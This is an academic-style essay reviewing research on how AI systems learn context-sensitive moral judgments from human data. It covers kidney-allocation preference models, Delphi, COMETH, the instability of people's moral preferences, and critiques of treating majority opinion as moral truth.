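These comparisons all treat human sensitivity to circumstances as the standard for AI, which is doubtful, most clearly in cases involving family. Sauter and Schirmer call people's greater willingness to break rules for relatives "parochialism", but they also cite a theory that moral obligations depend on the relationship between people. They warn against treating human judgment as an ideal to copy.

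Philosophers have long disagreed about whether relationships should affect moral judgments. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which one can save either a great archbishop, whose writings will benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. Godwin thought one should save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. Bernard Williams thought this kind of impartiality could go badly wrong. He said that a man who sees his wife and a stranger drowning has "one thought too many" if he first checks whether morality permits him to save his wife. Godwin's view implies that the human shift of 0.122 for relationships is mostly prejudice and that a model that shifts less is doing better, while Williams's view implies that such a model may be missing something important.

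Most people would probably accept each view in some settings. It is acceptable for a father to spend his savings on his daughter's treatment when the money could save several strangers, but a transplant surgeon who moves her own daughter up the waiting list abuses her position. The relationship gives the father a strong reason to help his daughter, while the surgeon must ignore it, which fits Dancy's holism.

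In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 dilemmas that researchers had previously given to Iranian participants. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models sometimes followed a moral rule and sometimes favoured the best total outcome, contrary to the common belief that AI only adds up consequences. But the dilemmas differ in many ways, so the results don't show how much the family relationship affected the verdicts. No experiment could show how much it ought to matter to someone who is both the director and a parent.

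A model has no family, so a small shift in response to a question about what it would do if a gang kidnapped "your family" might mean that it underrates family ties or that it has no ties of its own to consider. An artificial moral adviser instead has to judge how much weight the *user's* family should have in the user's decision, which depends on whether the user is asking as a father or as a surgeon. Sauter and Schirmer's figure of 0.122 is an average over 20 dilemmas, so a developer could tune a model to match it exactly and the model could still favour relatives in the wrong cases.

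## Learning moral context from human judgments

Researchers can collect people's moral verdicts on many cases and use a program to infer which circumstances changed them, rather than tune a model to match an average. They then don't have to specify in advance what a father may do for his daughter that a surgeon may not. They still have to decide how the program will represent a circumstance, whether as a number with a weight, a few words in a sentence, or a sign that the case belongs to a certain type.

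### Weights for two patients

Preference models use numbers. With a weight w for each of a patient's features x, the simple version described earlier can be written as:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(people choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) estimated scores like these from surveys. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets priority. People most often said that age should count, although the question had given it as an example. Behaviour such as drinking came next, and then general health. Another 289 people chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem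 or a skin cancer in remission. Dickerson and colleagues later compared these 289 people's answers with those of LLMs.

The published scores imply weights of roughly 2.4 for being young, 2.0 for drinking little and 1.2 for not having had cancer. If neither has had cancer, a young heavy drinker therefore scores 0.4 higher than an old light drinker and should be chosen about 60% of the time. If only the young drinker has had cancer, he scores 0.8 lower and should be chosen about 31% of the time. As in the invented kidney example earlier, a third fact can reverse the choice without any change in the weights.

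Fixed weights fit these answers well. Freedman and colleagues also scored each of the eight patients separately, without assuming that a feature always counts the same, and being young was still worth between 2.2 and 2.7 whatever the patient's other features. Holists might reply that the survey was unlikely to show a feature's weight changing with context. It had only three features, and it is hard to think of a patient for whom having had cancer would be a point in favour.

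The researchers used the scores only to break ties between ways of matching donors and patients that produced the same number of transplants. In simulations, the most favoured type of patient got a kidney nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference.

Pooling people's answers also hides whether each person is torn or people hold firm but opposing views. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that using a single set of scores means assuming that people's preferences are fairly similar.

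### When one fact changes how another counts

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to each person's judgments instead of pooling them. In these models, the value of one feature can change how another counts. One participant, P4, considered how much longer a patient would live after the transplant only when the patient had no dependents. P4 also saw a big difference between having no dependents and having one, but little between one and two.

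P4's rule is a small example of holism. Extra years of life are a reason to choose a patient only if the patient has no dependents, so having no dependents is an enabler. A model with one fixed weight for extra years cannot represent this rule, because it gives those years some value for parents too.

Learning such rules barely improved predictions, though. In kidney surveys with 55 participants in total, the new models predicted about 90% of choices, and ordinary models with fixed weights predicted 89 to 90%. For P4, the new models predicted 78% and the ordinary ones 76%. The gap was a little wider, at 89% and 85%, for five simulated decision-makers programmed to follow rules like P4's.

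These figures don't show that exceptions are unimportant. A model can evidently get nine choices in ten right without having learned how a person treats circumstances, because most choices don't depend on exceptions. If one patient drinks far more than the other, both kinds of model will probably predict P4's choice correctly. Their predictions differ when two parents would gain different amounts of life, a difference that P4 would ignore but a model with fixed weights would count. Such a pair might be rare in a survey and still turn up in a hospital.

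### A procedure that starts with people's own reasons

Somebody has to choose the features before a preference model can weigh them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a way to choose them without relying on the researchers' own moral views. They reject programming a machine with general principles, because moral theories disagree about the principles and words like "justice" are too vague to program. They also reject having a machine learn from raw descriptions of cases with no guidance. The machine would need an enormous amount of data because any word might matter, and it could predict a verdict without revealing anyone's reasons for it.

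Their hybrid gets the features from people and the weights from machine learning:

1. Ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the list by clarifying vague answers, merging duplicates and adding features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Ask new participants whether they accept the edited list.
4. Invent pairs of patients for whom the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
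5. Fit a model to each person's choices.
6. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The fourth step exists because people seem better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly as features are added. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, but ten features make 1,024 patients and more than half a million pairs. Researchers can ask about only a small fraction of these, so they have to guess which conflicts will be informative.

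Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose a patient. For the last and most ambitious step, they would like a program to predict what that surgeon would decide if rested, informed and impartial. To estimate the effect of ignorance, researchers could give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To reduce racial bias, they could leave race out of the descriptions, then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of being chosen, since details such as postcode can stand in for race. The surgeon would still make the decision, but if the program predicted a different choice, that would be a reason to stop and think, or to call somebody.

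Correcting for confusion could easily remove some context sensitivity too. Suppose someone gives a lot of weight to age when they know nine facts about each patient, but not when they know three. The nine facts may have overwhelmed them, so they fixed on age, or the six additional facts may have given them a good reason to care more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

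They also doubt that moral considerations have simple weights. Many people see having five children as a reason to give a parent a kidney, but perhaps not if the parent has been convicted of child abuse. As with the gun and the police uniform, somebody has to think of the combination before a model can learn it.

### Delphi

Delphi, a program released in 2021 and now of historical interest, needed no list of features. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude". To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Norm Bank, the collection from which Shaw and colleagues later took everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version published in 2025, describes the training.

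The Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans. The team combined four existing collections and multiplied the examples by rewording them, so there are fewer separate human opinions than judgments. For instance, from the statement that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, they also made the statement that it is *rude* to do so, which Delphi had to learn to reject.

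Delphi handled some changes of circumstance well. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labeled throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meat ball rude. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this more systematically. When they added context to a simple action, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the same amount.

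On Norm Bank cases it had not seen in training, Delphi agreed with people 92.8% of the time. With no examples in their prompts, GPT-4 agreed 79.5% of the time and the older GPT-3 only 60.2%. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and a version of Delphi trained on a thousandth of the data reached 86.9%. Jiang and colleagues take Delphi's lead as a sign that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but much of that lead may have come from learning what kind of answer the Norm Bank contains, which takes relatively few examples.

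Delphi sometimes made bizarre mistakes that people rarely would, and Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a question it could get wrong. This question has the same grammatical form as the one about the bear, a terrible act followed by a good purpose. A program that has learned that good purposes can excuse killing also has to learn how much killing they can excuse. Delphi's answers also didn't reflect that many people in India consider eating with the left hand unclean. In a test with 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", it got 1.3% wrong, most often those about people who were poor or homeless. Some of these answers may have described how the world is, because the error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

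The team tried two ways to reduce Delphi's errors. The first added about 200,000 corrected answers to questions the public had put to Delphi online, which reduced errors on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This version breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, applies the rules, and selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict on achieving a greater good is positive, but this conflicts with its verdict on genocide and with the rule against killing, so the final answer is negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on deliberately provocative questions but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

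The rules also let people trace the reasons for a verdict. In the original Delphi, a circumstance was just more words in the description, and nobody could inspect the program to find out which words had changed the verdict. To learn whether mentioning the child had excused the person who killed the bear, a user had to delete the child from the description and ask again.

### How COMETH builds a context

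In December 2025, Morlat and colleagues presented COMETH, an attempt to make contexts explicit. The example of the farmer who shot a stranger comes from the survey it is based on.

The survey's 300 vignettes cover six actions, 50 each: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. The researchers started from the harder dilemmas in MoralChoice, kept those in which an action broke exactly one of Gert's rules, and used GPT-4 and their own rewriting to produce variations. Each vignette describes something another person has already done. The 101 participants answered "blame", "neutral" or "support", and about 17 of them judged each vignette.

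COMETH first groups the vignettes by action. An LLM reduces each vignette to a short phrase such as "performs euthanasia", another program turns the phrases into numbers, and a standard method sorts them into six groups. This keeps a lie and a mercy killing apart even if people rated them alike. The LLM turned out to be unnecessary for these vignettes, since sorting the original texts scored 0.976 out of 1 at recovering the six actions, while the best result with an LLM was 0.90. Morlat and colleagues point out that the vignettes have similar wording, and that more varied accounts might be harder to sort without the LLM.

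Next, COMETH divides the vignettes about each action into contexts, using only how people rated them. It takes the vignettes one at a time and compares the shares of blame, neutral and support with the average shares in each existing context. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over the three answers

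Here p is an answer's share in the new vignette and q is its share in the context. If the vignette's divergence from the nearest context is below 0.12, it joins that context and shifts the context's average slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new context.

Contexts can become more alike as they grow, so COMETH also checks for pairs that are nearly the same. It averages the two, giving more weight to the one with more vignettes, and measures how far each diverges from that average. If the mean of the two divergences is below 0.03, it merges the contexts. This process produced four to six contexts for each of the six actions.

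### The farmer's case, step by step

The nearest context for killing to protect had almost exactly the same share of support as the farmer's case, but less blame and more neutral answers. The calculation is:

| Answer | Farmer (p) | Context (q) | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.176 | 0.081 | 0.137 |
| Neutral | 0.235 | 0.332 | −0.081 |
| Support | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.056 |

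*The farmer's divergence from the nearest context, calculated from figures reported by Morlat and colleagues.*

The total is about 0.06, which is below 0.12, so the farmer's case joins the context.

This result is shakier than it looks because it rests on only about 17 raters. Morlat and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing COMETH on artificial data with 1,000 answers for each case. With 17 answers, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.06 and would push roughly one in eight vignettes that belong in the context over the threshold. If two more people had blamed the farmer instead of supporting him, his case would have been too far from this context to join it.

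A new vignette has no ratings, so COMETH has to place it by its content. An LLM reads the finished contexts and lists five features for each, avoiding moral words. "Consent expressed by the victim" is one example. The LLM then marks every feature as present or absent in every vignette. From these marks, COMETH learns how much importance to give each feature, and scores how well a vignette fits each context. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

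probability of a context = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the contexts)

For the farmer's case, the five scores give the context above a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.20 if all five were equal. If the other four contexts had equal scores, this one would need to score only 0.9 higher to reach 0.38, so the placement is fairly uncertain. COMETH then takes the most probable context and predicts its most common answer, which here is "support". Most of the people who judged the farmer gave the same answer.

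### Sixty per cent, compared with what

COMETH's predictions matched the majority's answer about 60% of the time. Morlat and colleagues report that the same LLMs matched it only about 30% of the time when asked just for a verdict. Random guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so 30% is a very weak baseline.

The LLMs were also small or mid-sized open models, and some of their failures were answers that didn't follow the required form. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about 35% of the time. The detailed figures seem to count unusable answers as matches with human judgments. Under one instruction, Llama is listed as agreeing with people on 98% of the euthanasia cases, even though it gave no usable answer in 94% of them. Counting unusable answers as failures gives average agreement of about 16% for Llama, 28% for Mistral 7B and 45% for Qwen3-Next-80B, which average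 to the reported 30%. Qwen offers the fairest comparison because it always answered in the right form.

| Action | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen | If COMETH always chose the right context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 94% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 86% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 98% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 78% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% | 92% |
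| Average | 45% | 59% | 90% |

*How often predictions matched the majority's answer, averaged over different wordings of the instructions. Calculated from results reported by Morlat and colleagues.*

With Qwen, COMETH raised agreement by 14 percentage points instead of doubling it. Agreement rose a great deal for killing, stealing and euthanasia, but fell for protests and both kinds of lie. The last column is not a prediction, since COMETH made the contexts from the same ratings it is matching. But it does show that once a vignette is in the right context, its majority verdict is nearly always the usual one for that context. Most of the errors come from reading a vignette and putting it in the wrong context.

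COMETH may not have learned anything useful about protests. On average across the three LLMs, it was right 47% of the time. When the researchers sorted the same ratings with a standard method, two groups accounted for 96% of the majority verdicts on protests, so a program that always gave the more common of the two answers would have been right at least 48% of the time.

Better features can help with some actions. With features that the researchers had assigned by hand when writing the vignettes, agreement on protests rose to 94%, but it was only 44% for killing to protect and 20% for self-interested lies. The average over all six actions was again 59%, and neither the researchers' features nor the LLMs' worked for every action.

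There are two more reasons to be cautious about the comparison. COMETH learned from people's ratings of 48 vignettes about an action before predicting the other two, while the LLMs it was compared with saw no ratings. GPT-3's improvement on the Norm Bank shows that a few examples can help an LLM a lot, even without any contexts. Also, the LLM that listed the features seems to have read all 50 vignettes, including the two COMETH had to predict. Some features, such as "Firewood from neighbor" and "Toys from peers", are so specific that they may describe a single vignette. COMETH would probably do worse on cases written after the features were listed.

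### A context made of ratings

COMETH groups cases by how much people approved of them and looks for the facts afterwards. Its "contexts" are therefore closer to levels of approval than to contexts in the ordinary sense, which are sets of facts that help to explain why people approve or disapprove of an act.

Two cases can easily reach the same level of support for different reasons. Suppose 59% of people support the farmer because they imagine he was in danger, and 59% support a bodyguard who shoots a man running at a singer because they think a bodyguard's job is to take no chances. COMETH would put both cases in one context. The LLM would then have to find a feature that they share and other cases lack. There may be no such feature, which could be why the LLM came up with firewood and toys.

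Defining contexts by ratings keeps researchers from imposing their own view of what a moral context is, because they do not need to decide which facts matter. COMETH's contexts were also more stable than those from the standard method, and they separated cases that 40% of people condemned from cases that 80% condemned. But the standard method accounted for the majority's verdicts equally well with half as many groups, so it is not clear that the finer divisions correspond to anything people had in mind.

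The features can also be false. In the published example, the LLM marked "Armed attacker" as present in the farmer's case, although the vignette mentions no weapon. Some of the farmer's supporters may have made the same assumption, and the false feature may even have helped COMETH predict their verdict. The LLM made similar mistakes in a vignette about a father who steals food for his starving children, marking the theft as taking place during a disaster and the food as coming from neighbours, a warehouse, a fruit stall and a cafeteria.

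The mistake about the farmer matters most when the circumstances change. COMETH has already recorded an armed attacker, so if the stranger does raise a rifle, its prediction will stay the same unless some other feature changes too. It could match the popular verdict on the farmer without responding to the fact that ought to affect that verdict most. Measuring agreement on separate vignettes would not reveal this, which is why tests like the one by Sauter and Schirmer also measure shifts in judgment.

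Someone who reads the list of features can at least see the mistaken "Armed attacker", check it against the vignette and strike it out. In Delphi, the same false assumption could have influenced the verdict without leaving anything for a user to check. For a surgeon or a judge who has to answer for a decision, being able to find such mistakes may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Larger models and later designs

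Morlat and colleagues did not test COMETH against the strongest LLMs of its time, and LLMs have improved a lot since. A larger model would probably be better at answering in the right form and at noticing that the farmer's vignette contains no weapon. Those improvements would raise the scores of both COMETH and the LLM alone, so COMETH's advantage could shrink or disappear. Prompting also matters, and the LLMs in the comparison had to give a verdict without being asked to reason first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test on rule-breaking in which a model prompted to reason in steps predicted people's judgments better than one given an ordinary prompt.

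The best evidence about model size comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people in 230 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger LLMs agree closely with people's overall preferences but exaggerate them, so a model may nearly always choose an option that people only lean towards. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to 75 model versions, the largest with about a trillion parameters.

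Exaggerating the majority view doesn't lower a score like COMETH's, which counts only whether a prediction matches the majority. If 59% of people support the farmer, a model that always supports him gets a perfect score, but it would do badly on a test of whether it could predict that 18% blamed him. Morlat and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a later version could express uncertainty, decline to answer, or ask more people about cases where they disagree.

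Other researchers have tried to handle context without collecting ratings for each type of case. Because different situations call for different values, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) uses several AI agents, each trained to follow one moral value, and combines their answers in repeated rounds. In the farmer's case, an agent trained to prevent harm might object to the shot, while one trained to value loyalty to family might defend it. This makes a conflict of values explicit, which COMETH does not. But the agents would all read the same vignette. If one wrongly assumed that the stranger had a rifle, combining their answers would correct the mistake only if the others had not made it too.

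## What data on human judgments leave out

A system that learns from human judgments gets very little information about each case. For the farmer who shot a stranger, it gets one vignette and about seventeen answers. These don't show why most of those people supported him, whether they would do so again next week, or whether they were right. Collecting more answers of the same kind would reduce the effects of chance but leave all three questions open.

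### The reasoning behind an answer

To find out how people reach such answers, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Interviewees imagined sitting on a hospital committee and said which facts about a patient should count. They then chose one patient from each of three pairs, explaining their reasoning aloud. The descriptions covered six facts, including the years of life the transplant would add, the patient's number of dependents and the time already spent waiting. The researchers built the first pair around two facts the interviewee had called relevant, with each fact favouring a different patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and split the interviewees 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

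Interviewees disagreed about what should count. Many wanted to favour patients with dependents because the transplant would help more people, while others thought this unfair to people without children. They also counted the same fact for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as suffering already endured, and some as a place in a queue. Some counted past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness.

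These two views of drinking lead to the same verdict on a man who still drinks heavily, but they could easily lead to different verdicts on a man who has been sober for ten years. Under the first view, there is little reason to keep counting his past drinking against him, but under the second there might still be. If no patient in a survey has been sober that long, a preference model could give drinking the same weight whichever view the respondents hold.

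The interviewees also took shortcuts. Some ignored small differences between patients, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list. Some gave each patient a point for every advantage, and others decided a hard case on one fact. One counted two dependents the same as one, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A modeller can handle that last rule by recording only whether a patient has any dependents, but other shortcuts are harder to model.

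One interviewee looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and the interviewee has to choose between these patients two at a time:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

*An invented example of choosing by years of life unless they are close.*

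A beats B, because three years is close and A has more dependents. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because six years is not close. If each patient had a score, A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Changing the weights or adding one for a combination of facts about one patient doesn't help, because how much A's dependents matter depends on who the other patient is.

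The interviewee probably would not want a machine to copy this. Anyone who saw all three patients together would have to give up one of the three choices. Keswani and colleagues want models to keep people's considered rules and drop their slips, but here a considered rule causes the inconsistency.

Weighted formulas also have more support than the interviews might suggest. Most interviewees said that weighing the facts was close to what they were trying to do, although they couldn't give exact weights. In the surveys by Cousins and colleagues, fixed weights predicted about nine choices in ten. The reasons people give may also be justifications they thought of afterwards, and three choices per person are too few to check this. The interviews are better evidence that people's reasons vary than that simple models usually get wrong which patient a person would choose.

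Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while talking. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to count it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of some of their answers, and several said that more information might change them. In an ordinary survey, the researchers would have recorded a reluctant guess the same way as a firm conviction.

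### The same question on different days

People also change their answers without discussing the case with anyone. For the 2024 paper *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

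When nearly everybody agreed about a pair of patients, individuals chose the same patient about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they went against their usual choice about 10 to 15% of the time in the detailed results, or 10 to 18% in the paper's summary. This measure can't go above 50%, since a person's usual choice is the one they make at least half the time. It also understates how often two answers from the same person would differ. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time would give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Most surveys ask each question only once, so they can't measure this inconsistency.

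Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants chose inconsistently. In the larger study, they had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so, compared with 9.1 when they didn't. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

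Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This small difference probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, while each model of the same person used just one. Even models of an imaginary participant who always followed one rule agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are not many to learn from.

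In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people, analysing 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, people went against their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

Participants whose answers and apparent weights both kept changing were harder to predict than consistent participants. Models fitted to one person at a time made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often for the inconsistent group. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, partly because that model did worse for everybody. In three of four tests, predictions about the inconsistent group also got worse as more time passed after training.

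Some of this loss is unavoidable. If someone faced with the same case repeatedly chooses patient A 86% of the time and B otherwise, a model that always gives the same answer can be right at most 86% of the time, however well it captures that person's judgment. A low score may therefore mean that the model has missed something, or that the person's choices were inconsistent.

Developers should treat a changed answer differently depending on why it changed. Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients, A and B, six times. One chooses A three times and then B three times, while the other chooses A, B, B, A, B, A. Both have a stability of 50%. The first may have learned something, in which case a model should follow the later answers. The second seems more likely to be torn, or not to mind which patient is chosen.

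But a steady change can have causes other than learning. Many participants in the larger study relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or been bored after judging 60 pairs of patients for the third time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. The interviewee who began to count the ability to work gave a reason that a developer could assess and that a survey would have missed.

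Surveys work well enough for clear cases, where people hardly ever change their answers, so researchers could save repeated questions and interviews for the hard ones. But researchers can learn the most from the hard cases about how people trade one consideration against another, and a surgeon or a committee is most likely to want help with those cases.

### What a majority answer hides

Even if everyone were consistent, people would still disagree, and researchers often deal with this by keeping only the majority's answer. Suppose 100 people judge ten pairs of patients, each made up of a parent and someone who has waited longer. Sixty always choose the parent, and forty always choose the other patient. A model that always chooses the parent would match the majority on all ten pairs but disagree with forty of the people every time.

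Researchers can also leave out disagreement when they select cases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier paper on Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) mention that one of the collections they used had deliberately excluded divisive subjects such as mercy killing. They also tested Delphi against majority answers. However, when they later added corrected answers to questions from the public, they kept answers that conflicted with each other.

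An alternative is to train a model to predict how many people will give each answer. The researcher keeps all 100 answers and penalises the model for each one according to the probability it gave that answer:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the person's answer)

A forecast of 60% for the parent and 40% for the other patient has an average penalty of 0.67. A forecast of 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.85, because the penalty is large for each of the forty people who chose the other patient. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by forecasting the true split.

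Asking people the same question repeatedly can help show whether a split of 60 to 40 comes from two firm camps or from people who are torn. In one of the pairs used by Boerstler and colleagues, patient A received 52.9% of the choices. Individuals chose their preferred patient 86% of the time. That figure would have been only a little over half if everyone had been torn, so most of the disagreement was between people who held fairly steady views.

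When people fall into groups that consistently disagree, a separate model for each person makes sense for an adviser that serves one user, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs one policy for everybody. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies for such decisions, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to agree. Some people in the minority might then persuade some in the majority, which can't happen when a researcher only counts their answers.

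A system could also abstain when opinion is too divided. With a threshold of 75%, it would give no verdict on the farmer, whom 59% supported, and could report the split instead. That would be a reasonable answer from a chatbot, but it is less useful in a hospital, where somebody has to get the kidney. With a high threshold, the system would also give no verdict in most of the cases people find difficult.

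### Whether common opinion shows what is right

A system that perfectly predicted people's moral opinions might still be a poor guide to what they should think. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make this objection to Delphi and similar systems in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They compare averaging moral opinions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but we know this only because someone weighed the ox, and no similar measurement can check a moral verdict.

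Majorities have also been badly wrong. Talat and colleagues cite slavery, homophobia and discrimination against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe still support. A model trained on opinions from such a place could learn the prejudice and repeat it as a moral verdict. Societies have corrected errors like these partly because people argued against the common view, but people have no equivalent way to challenge an average of opinions.

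Suppose that moral questions have right answers and that 17 people judge a case independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 80% of the time. If a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 20% of the time. Combining opinions cancels the errors that people make separately but amplifies the ones they share. We cannot tell from the answers alone which kind of group gave them, because people who share a prejudice may agree just as strongly as people who are right.

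The Delphi team had two main reasons for training their model on examples. They thought AI systems could not apply abstract principles to complicated situations, and they did not think scientists should choose everyone's moral principles. The first reason has weakened since 2021, because current LLMs can discuss how a written principle applies to a new case. The second is still serious. If a few programmers wrote the rules, the rules would reflect the programmers' opinions instead of the public's, and might also reflect prejudices they share.

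The team also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could collect people's moral judgments and look for principles that explain them. Rawls required the judgments to come from competent people who had looked carefully into the facts, felt certain, and would judge similar cases the same way at other times. Quick answers from online workers often don't meet this standard, and many of the answers in the kidney studies wouldn't either. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct common opinion. Jiang and colleagues agree, and their attempts to combine Delphi with moral rules and extra training on social justice follow this idea.

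Delphi's developers replied to an early version of the criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They say that Delphi only describes what people believe, as the World Values Survey does when it reports moral opinions from around the world, and that researchers can report an opinion without endorsing it. This is true of the survey, but the comparison doesn't quite work for Delphi. A survey report might state that 80% of respondents in some country disapprove of an act, whereas Delphi answered "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that such an answer is a moral judgment whatever its developers intended, and users could easily take it as one.

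Developers could fix part of this by changing the wording. "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong" is a claim people can check, and it leaves the user free to disagree. It also makes clear whose opinions the model has learned and when they were collected. Without regular new data, a model will keep repeating old opinions after people have changed their minds. And if many people adopt a chatbot's verdicts, later surveys could partly measure the chatbot's own influence.

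Talat and colleagues also worry about accountability. A person who condemns the farmer can be asked to explain and defend the verdict. But a model's verdict depends on judgments from thousands of workers who never read about his case, and perhaps no particular person holds that view.

They conclude that such systems are unsafe however accurate they become, and that engineers should make machines safer directly, as they did with seat belts, instead of teaching them ethics. This seems right for a system whose verdicts take effect automatically, but it goes too far for one that only gives advice. The couple planning their wedding would have good reason to care if nine people in ten thought it unfair to ask the richer parents for more, though the couple would still need to ask why people thought so.

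### Whether better data would reduce resistance

If people resist machines because machines miss the particulars of a case, they should be less resistant to a system that learns those particulars better. The experiments described so far test this only indirectly. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when they described its care as personalised, but they did not make the AI itself more perceptive. The student workers who paid for discretion could get it only from a human. A more direct test would compare people's willingness to use two versions of the same adviser, one better at handling circumstances than the other.

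The kidney interviews suggest that such an improvement would ease some worries. One interviewee complained that AI systems "don't have my thought process", a problem that a personal model might partly fix. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys. Some hoped it would be less biased than they were, and one liked the idea of following a fair computer's answer without feeling guilty.

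But 17 of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously, with people overseeing it. Some feared that it would lack empathy or remove the human element from the decision, and better data on waiting times and dependents would not resolve those fears. Better data also would not satisfy someone who wants a person to answer for the decision, or who prefers to work out moral questions alone. People who like a verdict because it suits their politics might even prefer a less perceptive AI whose verdicts match their views.

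Making a machine more sensitive to context could also make some people trust it less. Myers and Everett's participants most trusted the adviser who never made an exception. A system that learned when most people would make exceptions might predict their judgments better but lose their trust by recommending an exception.
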